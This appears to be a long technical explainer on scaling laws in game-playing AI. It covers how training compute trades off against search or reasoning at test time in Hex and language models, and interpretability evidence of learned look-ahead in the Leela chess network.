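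The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago agree closely, and Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games might share exponents. Hex would have to be in a different class, because an exponent of 0.55 means a gain of 220 Elo points for ten times the compute, less than half of what Jones found for Hex. Neumann and Gros can't explain the difference, but they point out that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while theirs had a fixed depth. The power law appears in all three games, but its exponent doesn't always carry over from one board game to another, even when both studies use AlphaZero.

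The third row of the table follows from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with the number of parameters N, and as C^0.55 with compute C when the network is the best size for its budget, then the best N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger, and the rest of the compute goes to longer training. Kaplan and colleagues found a power law of the same kind for language models in 2020.

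Neumann and Gros extended this line to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and it implied that networks up to 100 times larger would have made better use of the same training compute. They don't claim this is true, because Go and chess are much bigger games and DeepMind used a different kind of network. The exponents for Oware imply a much smaller shortfall in network size. When the line is extended this far, a modest change in the exponent changes the recommended size enormously. A larger network is also slower to run, which matters when a program has limited time for each move.

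Language model researchers usually measure scaling by loss, the error in predicting text. In Connect Four, loss was a poor guide to playing strength. Neumann and Gros compared the networks' value estimates with the exact values from a perfect solver, on positions from random games. The error hardly changed with network size and rose for the largest networks, although Elo improved steadily until the networks neared perfect play. The choice of positions probably matters. In a later comparison that ranked positions by how often they occur in play, larger networks' estimates were clearly closer to the solver's values.

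### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, small and medium networks improved with size as expected, but the largest were much weaker than some of the smaller ones. In 2022 Neumann and Gros blamed the input format, because their Oware networks received whole numbers of seeds, while the other games used grids of zeros and ones. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same failure in checkers and proposed a different explanation, based on how often each position comes up.

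Zipf's law was first noticed in language, where the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that it might explain why language models improve so smoothly. In their account, a model learns separate skills, starting with the most frequently needed, and a larger model learns more of them. If the usefulness of each further skill falls as a power law, the total error will too.

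Board positions also follow Zipf's law, because the game tree branches. If every position offered ten moves and the players chose at random, the opening position would occur in every game, each of the ten positions after it in a tenth of games, and each of the next hundred in a hundredth. The 100th most common position would therefore be about a hundredth as common as the first. Neumann and Gros found nearly this pattern in games between trained networks, where the frequency of the nth most common position fell as 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0.

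The Connect Four networks also had their smallest errors on the most common positions, even though these come early in the game, where a solver needs the most time to work out who wins. This fits the idea that networks learn in order of frequency. But the error rose gradually as positions became rarer, whereas the theory assumes a sharp boundary between what a model has learned and what it hasn't. The theory's formula also fails to predict the scaling in these games, because it sets the rate at which loss falls with model size at α − 1, which would be zero or negative here. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that they have no complete theory linking the frequency of positions to Elo.

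In Oware and checkers, players keep removing pieces, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. A network is least needed for these late positions, because so few moves remain that search alone can find the best one. In Oware, the larger networks predicted late positions better than the smaller ones did, but early positions worse. The largest network at first improved on early positions, then lost some of that gain as training continued.

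Neumann and Gros suspect that the targets cause this. The right value for an opening position keeps changing as both players improve, while the value of an almost finished game stays the same. A large network may therefore retain what it learned about endings and forget what it learned about openings. Removing late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem, which counts against the simplest version of this hypothesis. Large networks had also failed on an unrelated toy problem, but they trained well there once each new network had to beat the current one before it could generate games. A rule like that could also limit forgetting, so the explanations from 2022 and 2024 may both be partly right.

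Extrapolating a straight line from the small and medium Oware networks would have wrongly predicted that larger ones would keep improving, and the line gave no sign of the break. The larger networks hadn't reached the game's ceiling, because Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Late positions were unusually frequent, which would have been a clue to anyone who checked.

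### Scaling curves from a broken recipe

Jang's attempt to use scaling laws in his Go project failed at an earlier stage because positions in his data were mislabelled. A scaling curve reflects the whole training recipe, including its bugs, so its slope can only show how much adding compute would help if the bugs remained.

Too little data can be just as misleading. In one of Jang's comparisons, networks with 10 million to 1 billion parameters all reached nearly the same best error on positions they hadn't trained on. The larger ones were overfitting, meaning they memorised their training games instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The smallest network therefore looked like the best choice at every compute budget. A researcher could have concluded from this that Go needs only small networks, when the problem was a shortage of games. Jones avoided this shortage because self-play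 kept generating new games.

The recipe and the data therefore have to work before the curve is worth fitting. Jang still sees a use for such predictions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggests asking an automated researcher to forecast the win rate or scaling curve that a new idea will produce. Playing the games would then test the forecast and make cheating hard.

### Fits for reinforcement learning on language models

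For language models, the closest counterpart to Jones's study is much more expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each of these 16 times at regular intervals during training. They then fitted the average pass rate R to the compute C spent so far:

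R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1, the pass rate is 0.4 at C_mid and 0.5 at three times C_mid.

In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. With a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

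This is mathematically the same curve that Neumann and Gros use for the chance of winning a board game. A player trained with compute C beats one trained with compute C′ with probability 1 / (1 + (C′/C)^α), so C_mid corresponds to the opponent's compute and B to α. The match means little, because Khatri and colleagues chose the curve for giving more stable fits than a plain power law. Jones found that a similar S-shaped curve fitted his data as well as straight lines, but he kept the lines because their parameters were easier to interpret.

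The two studies also made different kinds of prediction. Jones used easier problems to predict the compute needed for a harder one, while Khatri and colleagues predicted how a run would continue for two or three times as long with the same model and problems. They also had to estimate their ceiling, whereas the ceiling in Hex is perfect play, which is determined by the rules of the game. Their best recipe had an estimated ceiling of 0.61, although a perfect solver would score 1.

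That ceiling depends on details of the training method. Calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function also moved it substantially, while most of the other choices tested mainly affected how fast the model reached it. Some methods that led at small budgets had lower ceilings and fell behind later, so anyone comparing methods at a small budget by current pass rate alone would have picked the wrong one.

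Fitting the curve can reveal this early, but only if the run is long enough to fit. Khatri and colleagues generally left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits unstable. Jones trained all his networks in a third as many GPU-hours, on much slower chips. Khatri and colleagues also found that the predictions were reliable only for stable recipes. Jang had the same problem at a much smaller scale.

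Khatri and colleagues' formula has no term for model size or problem difficulty, so it cannot predict what happens when the model changes. They had to train the larger model to learn that it matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, a result noted in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a later study of how to scale the compute used to sample a model's attempts, cites both Khatri and colleagues' paper and Jones's.

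### A board size for language

Khatri and colleagues varied model size, the number of attempts per training step, the maximum answer length, and the mix of mathematics and code. Increasing the board size in Hex makes the problem harder while keeping everything else the same, and none of these four variables does that.

Ordinary mathematics problems have no single number, like the board size b, that researchers can vary to change the difficulty. An olympiad problem differs from a school exercise in both the knowledge it requires and the kind of idea that solves it. Researchers could rank problems by how often a model solves them, but the ranking would depend on the model, and using it to predict the model's performance would be partly circular.

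Artificial tasks such as multiplication come closer. The rules are the same for three-digit and nine-digit numbers, a program can check every answer, and more digits mean more work. A researcher could train a language model on numbers of three to six digits, fit a formula like Jones's, and predict the compute needed for nine. But longer numbers would be less familiar as well as harder, because a pretrained language model has seen far more short multiplications than long ones. Jones's networks started from random weights, so they had no prior exposure to boards of any size.

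## Exchanging training compute for search at play time

The Hex ratings described so far came from players that searched 64 nodes (equivalently, 64 simulations) per move, as they had in training. Jones also tested a selection of his 9×9 snapshots with trees of 1 to 512 nodes, without changing the networks' weights. Each snapshot's Elo followed an S-curve against the logarithm of the number of nodes, so a larger tree could make the same network much stronger, up to a point.

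Jones then looked for combinations of training and search that reach the same Elo, and found that ten times more train-time compute replaces about fifteen times the test-time compute. Suppose a network searches 64 nodes per move. With ten times the training compute, it needs only about 4 nodes (64/15) to play as well as before. The exchange ends at one node, the smallest possible search, where the network plays its most probable move. At this rate, a 64-node player reaches that limit with about 34 times its original training compute.

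The extra training compute is far larger than the search compute it saves on each move. A Hex network with 500,000 parameters needs about 500,000 operations per forward pass, so searching 4 nodes instead of 64 saves 30 million operations per move. Raising its training compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations adds 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, which the savings in search offset only after 300 million moves.

Jones was surprised that test-time search could so easily stand in for training, since it uses so much less compute. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that could arise. Training therefore takes far more compute, but every later game benefits from it.

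### Where the exchange runs out in Hex

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended this experiment for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They fitted the formula

Elo = E + f(log C) + g(log M)

where E is a constant, C is training compute, M is the number of nodes, and f and g are both S-curves. The exchange rate depends on how steep the two curves are. If ten times more training adds 500 points and ten times more search adds 425, then ten times more training replaces 10^(500/425), or about 15, times the search.

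The exchange rate changes near the ends of the curves. For weak players in the fit, ten times the training reduced the search needed by a factor of a little over 40. For strong players, 40 times the training reduced it by a factor of only about 13, or 5 for each tenfold increase in training. Once a player was within 500 points of perfect play, a larger network could no longer improve it without more search, and at perfect play no further exchange was possible. Jones's figure of fifteen looks like an average over players of very different strengths.

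### Early evidence from language models

Besides Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed other cases, including overtraining, or training a smaller model on more data than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. They estimated that about 16 times more training compute could let a language model run on a fifth of the compute. They also looked at repeated sampling, where a model writes many answers and a filter or checker picks from them. On programming problems with only ten submissions allowed, about 28 times more sampling replaced ten times the training. With unlimited submissions, they estimated that a million times more sampling might replace a thousand times the training. They advised scepticism about that estimate because it extends the fitted curve to twice the range of the data.

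They had too little data to quantify the effect of chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. A year later, this became the main use of test-time compute. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose steadily with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent on each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads the chart as showing that accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times more test-time compute. He finds the same rise in several other models and benchmarks, but not all.

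*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the exchange more directly. It compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on high-school competition mathematics. The smaller model was given the extra compute the larger one would have used, either to revise its answers or to search among them with the help of a trained checker.

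How much extra that is depends on how heavily people use the model. By the usual estimate, a model with N parameters needs 6N operations for each training token and 2N for each token it processes in use. If both models train on X tokens and the larger one processes Y tokens in use, the totals match when the smaller model uses k times as much compute per answer, where

k = 14 + 39 · X/Y

The smaller model gets about 400 times the compute per answer if Y is a tenth of X, but only 18 times if Y is ten times X.

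The smaller model often did better than the larger one on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, more test-time compute helped very little, and the larger model was a better use of compute. Snell and colleagues ranked difficulty by how often the smaller model solved each question in 2,048 attempts. Choosing a method to suit the difficulty made test-time compute up to four times more efficient than picking the best of many answers, but they did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty.

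*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports more extreme cases, including one in which a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Again, the best way to use the compute depended heavily on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem.

These results show that language models have the same general kind of trade-off between training compute and inference compute as Hex programs. The results come mostly from mathematics and programming, where answers are comparatively easy to check.

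### One long text instead of a tree

A Hex player's search is ordinary code that runs with any network and any number of nodes. A reasoning model has to learn during training how to use a longer text, often without a separate value network to evaluate its reasoning so far. This makes train-time and test-time compute much harder to separate than in Hex. Ord estimates that in the first move from a base model to a reasoning model, training let the model make productive use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and that the longer chains accounted for most of the improvement. More training reduces the search a Hex player needs to reach a given strength, but in a reasoning model it can also increase the amount of test-time compute worth using.

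The two methods also recover from mistakes differently. A tree search can abandon a bad branch, but a false start in a single text remains in the text and can influence every later token unless the model has learned to notice the mistake and abandon it.

Experimenters also have less control over the length of a model's written reasoning than over the size of a search tree. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to reason within stated token budgets and found only a modest correlation between the budget and the number of tokens used. With OpenAI's models, they could choose only low, medium or high effort and could not turn reasoning off.

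### The exchange rate

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the rate for language models. It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best in each group used to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best model trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with a tenth of that used 1.6 million. The paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but its token counts give a factor of 14.

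| Setting | Test-time compute that replaces ten times the training |
|---|---|
| Hex, overall (Jones) | 15× |
| Hex, weak players (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 40× |
| Hex, strong players (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 5× |
| Programming, ten submissions (Villalobos and Atkinson) | 28× |
| Science questions (Ruiloba Portilla) | 14×, in tokens |
| Competition mathematics, reinforcement learning only (Ord) | 3× |

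The 14 isn't directly comparable to Jones's 15, because it counts tokens, and a token from a smaller model takes less compute. If the models with a tenth of the training compute also had a third of the parameters, the ratio in compute would be about 5. Ruiloba Portilla also compared existing models from different companies and dates, so the groups differ in much more than training compute, whereas Jones varied the training and search of otherwise similar networks.

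The last row may be the closer counterpart to Hex, because Jones's networks learned entirely by reinforcement learning. On the o1 chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent. That is half the slope of the test-time curve, so ten times more reinforcement learning has the same effect as about three times more test-time compute. But o1 had already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning began. Neither comparison matches the conditions in Hex, and the choice between them changes the estimated trade-off by a factor of almost five.

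The rate can also vary between two models in the same family. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, which it released on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla found that on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. In Villalobos and Atkinson's formula for Hex, extra search adds the same number of points however well trained the network is. These two models don't fit that pattern, so a single rate for language models would be misleading even if measured carefully.

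### Plateaus

More test-time compute eventually stops helping in language models, as it does in Hex. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores levelled off with more tokens in every group. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and usually kept improving up to a higher token count, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens did not have the best score.

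The cost of approaching a plateau is clearer in data from METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI agent fails at it half the time. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) uses METR's cost curves to calculate what an agent costs for each hour a person would need to do the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The total cost rose from about $10 to $240, or roughly 25 times, for a task less than three times as long. Ord suspects that the price estimates for OpenAI's models were too high. If they were all too high by the same factor, that ratio would not change, but his comparison with human engineers, who cost about $120 per hour, would.

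Charts of test-time compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step multiplies the compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that a straight line on such a chart means each further percentage point takes exponentially more compute, and that the line is only the middle of an S-curve.

Blind repetition produces an S-curve as well. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and a perfect checker recognises success, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

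1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 per cent for one attempt, 10 per cent for ten, 63 per cent for a hundred and nearly 100 per cent for a thousand. For a single problem, going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about seven times as many attempts. On a benchmark with both easy and hard problems, the success rate rises over a wider range of attempts. Repeated attempts alone can produce an S-shaped curve, so the shared shape is weak evidence that Hex search and written reasoning work in similar ways.

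How well the exchange works also depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson expected it to work poorly on tasks that need specific facts, and Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) supports them. Experiments with Hex can't test this, because the rules contain everything a player needs, and a large enough search would find the best move without any training. A language model, by contrast, can't work out an obscure date by thinking for longer if the date isn't in its weights or prompt.

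### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues built tasks on which more reasoning makes the answers worse. In the simplest, a prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant statements, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. The irrelevant statements are numerical claims in one version and Python code in the other.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with numerical distractors and about 80 per cent with code distractors. It often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then went back to the distractors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with numerical distractors and rose with more reasoning effort with code distractors. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70 to 30 per cent with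 five numerical distractors.

R1 chose its own answer length in that last result. Gema and colleagues took five answers to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy at each rank. This keeps the question constant but doesn't establish that length caused the errors, because an answer may be long when the model is already failing to solve the problem. When they set the length budget themselves, R1's accuracy no longer declined but Opus 4's still did, so the evidence that extra length lowers accuracy is much stronger for Opus 4.

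They also reworded the counting questions to resemble famous paradoxes. On these questions, o3 became more accurate as distractors were added, possibly because the distractors hid the resemblance and stopped it from treating a trivial question as a hard one. When predicting grades, several models made sensible first guesses but shifted towards misleading features of the data as they reasoned for longer. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

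The tasks were designed to provoke errors, and the same study found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that more reasoning can make performance worse. Jones's 9×9 curves, by contrast, levelled off at large tree sizes but did not decline.

### The dispute over inference cost

Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly shifts costs from training to inference, which is running the trained model. The first reasoning models needed only about 1 per cent more training compute than the models they were based on, but their best results took about 30 times more compute per answer. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for each of these longer answers.

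Ord also thought that by late 2025, the period when reinforcement learning could improve models with little extra compute was nearly over. When reinforcement learning uses a hundredth of total training compute, a tenfold increase in it adds little to the total. Once it uses as much compute as the earlier training on text, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that matching a jump such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more training compute, would need a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

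That estimate depends partly on Hex. Ord cites Jones and Epoch AI for the claim that 100 times more training is worth 1,000 times more inference, then squares the 1,000 to get 1,000,000 because reinforcement learning has half the slope. But at Jones's rate, 10 times more training is worth 15 times more inference, so 100 times more training is worth 225 times more, and squaring that gives about 50,000. That would still be an enormous increase, but it is a twentieth of Ord's, and the Hex results don't justify using either figure for language models.

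Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can already solve a problem with enough test-time compute, adding more is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs. It mainly objects that the cost of any given capability falls quickly after the capability first appears, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The price per token had risen, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate.

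Epoch AI also doubts Ord's figure for reinforcement learning. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 chart, the chart has few points, and a better training method can change the slope. One published comparison, at much smaller scales, found that one method had more than twice the slope of another.

Ord's cost curves show what the newest capabilities cost when they arrive, and Epoch AI's figures show what the same capabilities cost later, so both trends can hold at once. Someone who can wait a year may pay a fraction of what a result from the newest model costs this month. Epoch AI acknowledges that the decline in price may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small, cheap models responsible for part of it.

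Ruiloba Portilla's later data fit neither side's strongest claim. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, so longer outputs can't explain all the progress, but he can't say how much of the rest came from more training compute and how much from better methods. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks is clearly falling, but the yearly rate is unclear. His median estimate is a 73-fold drop per year, while a weighted average of the same trends gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without the group that includes the very expensive o1.

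### The floor

With the least possible search, a Hex network plays from a single forward pass. On Villalobos and Atkinson's fit, training can bring such a player to about 500 points below perfect play, where it would win roughly one game in 19 against a perfect opponent. None of the language-model studies above looked for the equivalent, which would mean continuing to train a model, with its score held fixed, until it no longer needed written reasoning.

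The floor would also be harder to define, because even an immediate answer of ten tokens takes a language model ten forward passes. Some reasoning seems to be able to move from the text into the network, as search does in Hex. Epoch AI notes that models seem to be getting rapidly better at problems they have to solve in a single pass, so tasks that once required a long chain of reasoning may later need a much shorter one. But Epoch AI doesn't attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning, and says it may depend on larger models, which use more compute per token.

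## Look-ahead inside a single pass of a network

A Hex network that plays from a single forward pass has to choose its move using only the computation in its layers. Chess researchers have built strong networks of this kind and examined how one of them chooses its moves. It might recognise patterns, having been trained on many positions where a certain sacrifice wins. Or it might use look-ahead, which means computing the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one. The two are hard to tell apart from the moves alone, since a network that has learned enough patterns can play the same moves as one that looks ahead.

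### Chess without outer search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks at DeepMind to imitate the judgement of the chess engine Stockfish 16. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would take about 24 years to compute one after another. The largest network is a transformer with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It takes a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without showing the network any later position.

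In blitz (fast games) on Lichess, this player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against humans, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. The player also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles in which every move of the solution had to be right. Memorised positions can't explain this, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

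They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it. The search in those two rows is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with 400 simulations.

| Player | Elo without search | Elo with search | Puzzles without search | Puzzles with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2,299 | – | 95.4% | – |
| Leela, policy network | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
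| AlphaZero, policy network | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | – | 2,711 | – | 99.8% |

The transformer was rated 412 Elo points below the engine it learned from, which implies a score of about 9 per cent against that engine. Search added 566 points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. Comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within a row, because the programs differ in their training and in the game history they receive.

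Without search, the transformer has trouble finishing won games. In an overwhelming position, several moves fall into the highest of its 128 bands of winning chances, and it can switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. In one game against a human, a smaller version with 9 million parameters had a forced mate in three but played a move that led to mate in five. These networks also can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw, because their input is only the current board. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition. They also used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish rated all five above 99 per cent. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes a little search outside the network, in positions that were already won.

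A forward pass has as many steps as the network has layers, which limits how far ahead it could calculate. With the number of parameters held fixed, a smaller version of the network solved 55 per cent of puzzles with 2 layers, 41 with 4, 79.5 with 8, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. Extra layers would help if each carried a calculation one step further, but they could equally help the network recognise more complicated patterns.

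### Three tests for look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network with the outer search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token. Each layer therefore computes a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each square, so researchers can investigate what the network stores at that square.

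"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. It discards those that a smaller Leela network could solve, which probably needed no look-ahead, and those that the full Leela network got wrong, leaving about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the rook's future square, h4, should influence its choice of the knight move.

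To test this, they used activation patching. They made a corrupted copy of the board by changing one piece or square, choosing a change that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They ran the corrupted board through Leela and saved its activations. Then they ran the original board, but at one layer they overwrote the activations of a single square with the saved ones and let the pass finish. If the right move became much less likely, that square had held information the network needed. They measured the change in log odds,

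ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right move.

In layer 10, overwriting the square of the follow-up (the player's own next move, here the rook move to h4) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13. Jenner and colleagues also recorded, for each puzzle, the largest effect from any of the 61 squares other than the follow-up, first-move and corrupted squares. This averaged only 0.55, enough to take the probability from 50 per cent to 37. The corrupted square mattered most in early layers, the follow-up square in the middle layers, and the first-move square near the end.

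Attention heads carry information between squares in a transformer, such as from h4 to g6. Within a head, each square gives a weight to each of the 64 squares, making 4,096 weights in all, and takes in more information from squares with larger weights. One of Leela's 360 heads, L12H12, had a much larger effect than the rest when patched. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the single weight in it that lets the first move's square take in information from the follow-up square. In more than a tenth of puzzles, the log odds fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, but this is still a striking result for one of about 1.5 million attention weights. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

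Other heads connect squares according to how a piece moves. The team found 22 "knight heads", which connect squares a knight's move apart, along with 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. In the example puzzle, they would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. The network could then still account for the rook's move but not for what the rook would attack after it. The team tested this kind of blocking on puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up, and it lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of them. Blocking the heads of other piece types, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

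Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of another network's activations. Given the square of the first move, it scores every square y as the possible square of the follow-up:

score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(first)) + c

Here h(y) is the activations at y, h(first) is the activations at the first move's square, and U, V and c are learned. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right 15 per cent of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe couldn't simply have worked out the move from the board alone. The 92 per cent figure covers only puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

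### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play to the player's next move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' turns. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. At the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz puts the limit of the network's look-ahead near there. The study took two days on one consumer graphics card.

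The strength of these effects depends on where the pieces move. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed, as in the example puzzle. When the first three moves go to three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. The same patterns recur later in a line, so L12H12 plays much the same role for moves three to five as for moves one to three.

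Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the follow-up square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is good evidence that the network holds information about both lines in one pass. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the two moves share nearly all the probability, so lowering the probability of one automatically raises that of the other.

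### The heuristics objection

A sceptic could accept these measurements and still doubt that Leela looks ahead. Training might have taught the network many rules about the current position. One rule might favour a rook with a clear path to h4 when the enemy king is on that side, and another might favour a sacrifice that draws a pawn away. Activations on h4 would be important in such a network, and a probe could learn to predict the rook move from them, even though the network never computed what happens after the knight is taken.

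The probe result doesn't answer this objection, because the comparison with a random network shows only that training put the information there. Patching partly answers it. The weaker network hardly reacts to the corrupted boards, so rules that both networks have learned can't explain the effect, but a larger network could still have learned more elaborate ones. Removing the weight in L12H12 shows that the network uses information from h4 when it chooses the knight move, but elaborate rules might use that information too.

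The piece-movement heads are the hardest result to explain without look-ahead. The rook isn't on h4 yet, but the network has to compute what a rook there would attack, and the heads for other pieces are of little use for this. Computing what a piece will attack after a move it has not yet made is already a small amount of look-ahead, even if the network does it by applying a rule.

None of this shows how general the look-ahead is. Cruz's results could come from a collection of specialised routines, each handling a certain arrangement of moves, and Cruz says that the study cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. One experiment Cruz proposes is to change the rules of chess slightly. A general procedure ought to adapt better than patterns learned under the old rules.

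### Correct moves that later layers reject

Look-ahead and heuristics can also operate in the same network and lead to different moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to read out a move from Leela after every layer, skipping the contributions of all later layers. The playing strength at each layer can then be rated.

The rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, then slowly to 1,117 after layer 11. It rose to 2,268 over the last three layers, and this faster climb started in the layer that contains L12H12. The layers' rankings of the moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until near the end. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from queen moves to greedy captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

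The right move often appeared in a middle layer, but the network ended up choosing another. Sandmann and colleagues call puzzles where this happened "forgotten". Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68 per cent.

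The look-ahead seemed to be intact. The follow-up square was important in the same layers, and cutting the weight in L12H12 had similar effects. The probe found the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step, the part of a layer that processes each square separately.

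They suspected a learned preference for safe play, which suits ordinary games but not puzzles full of sacrifices. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found. It makes the network more aggressive, which helps in most puzzles.

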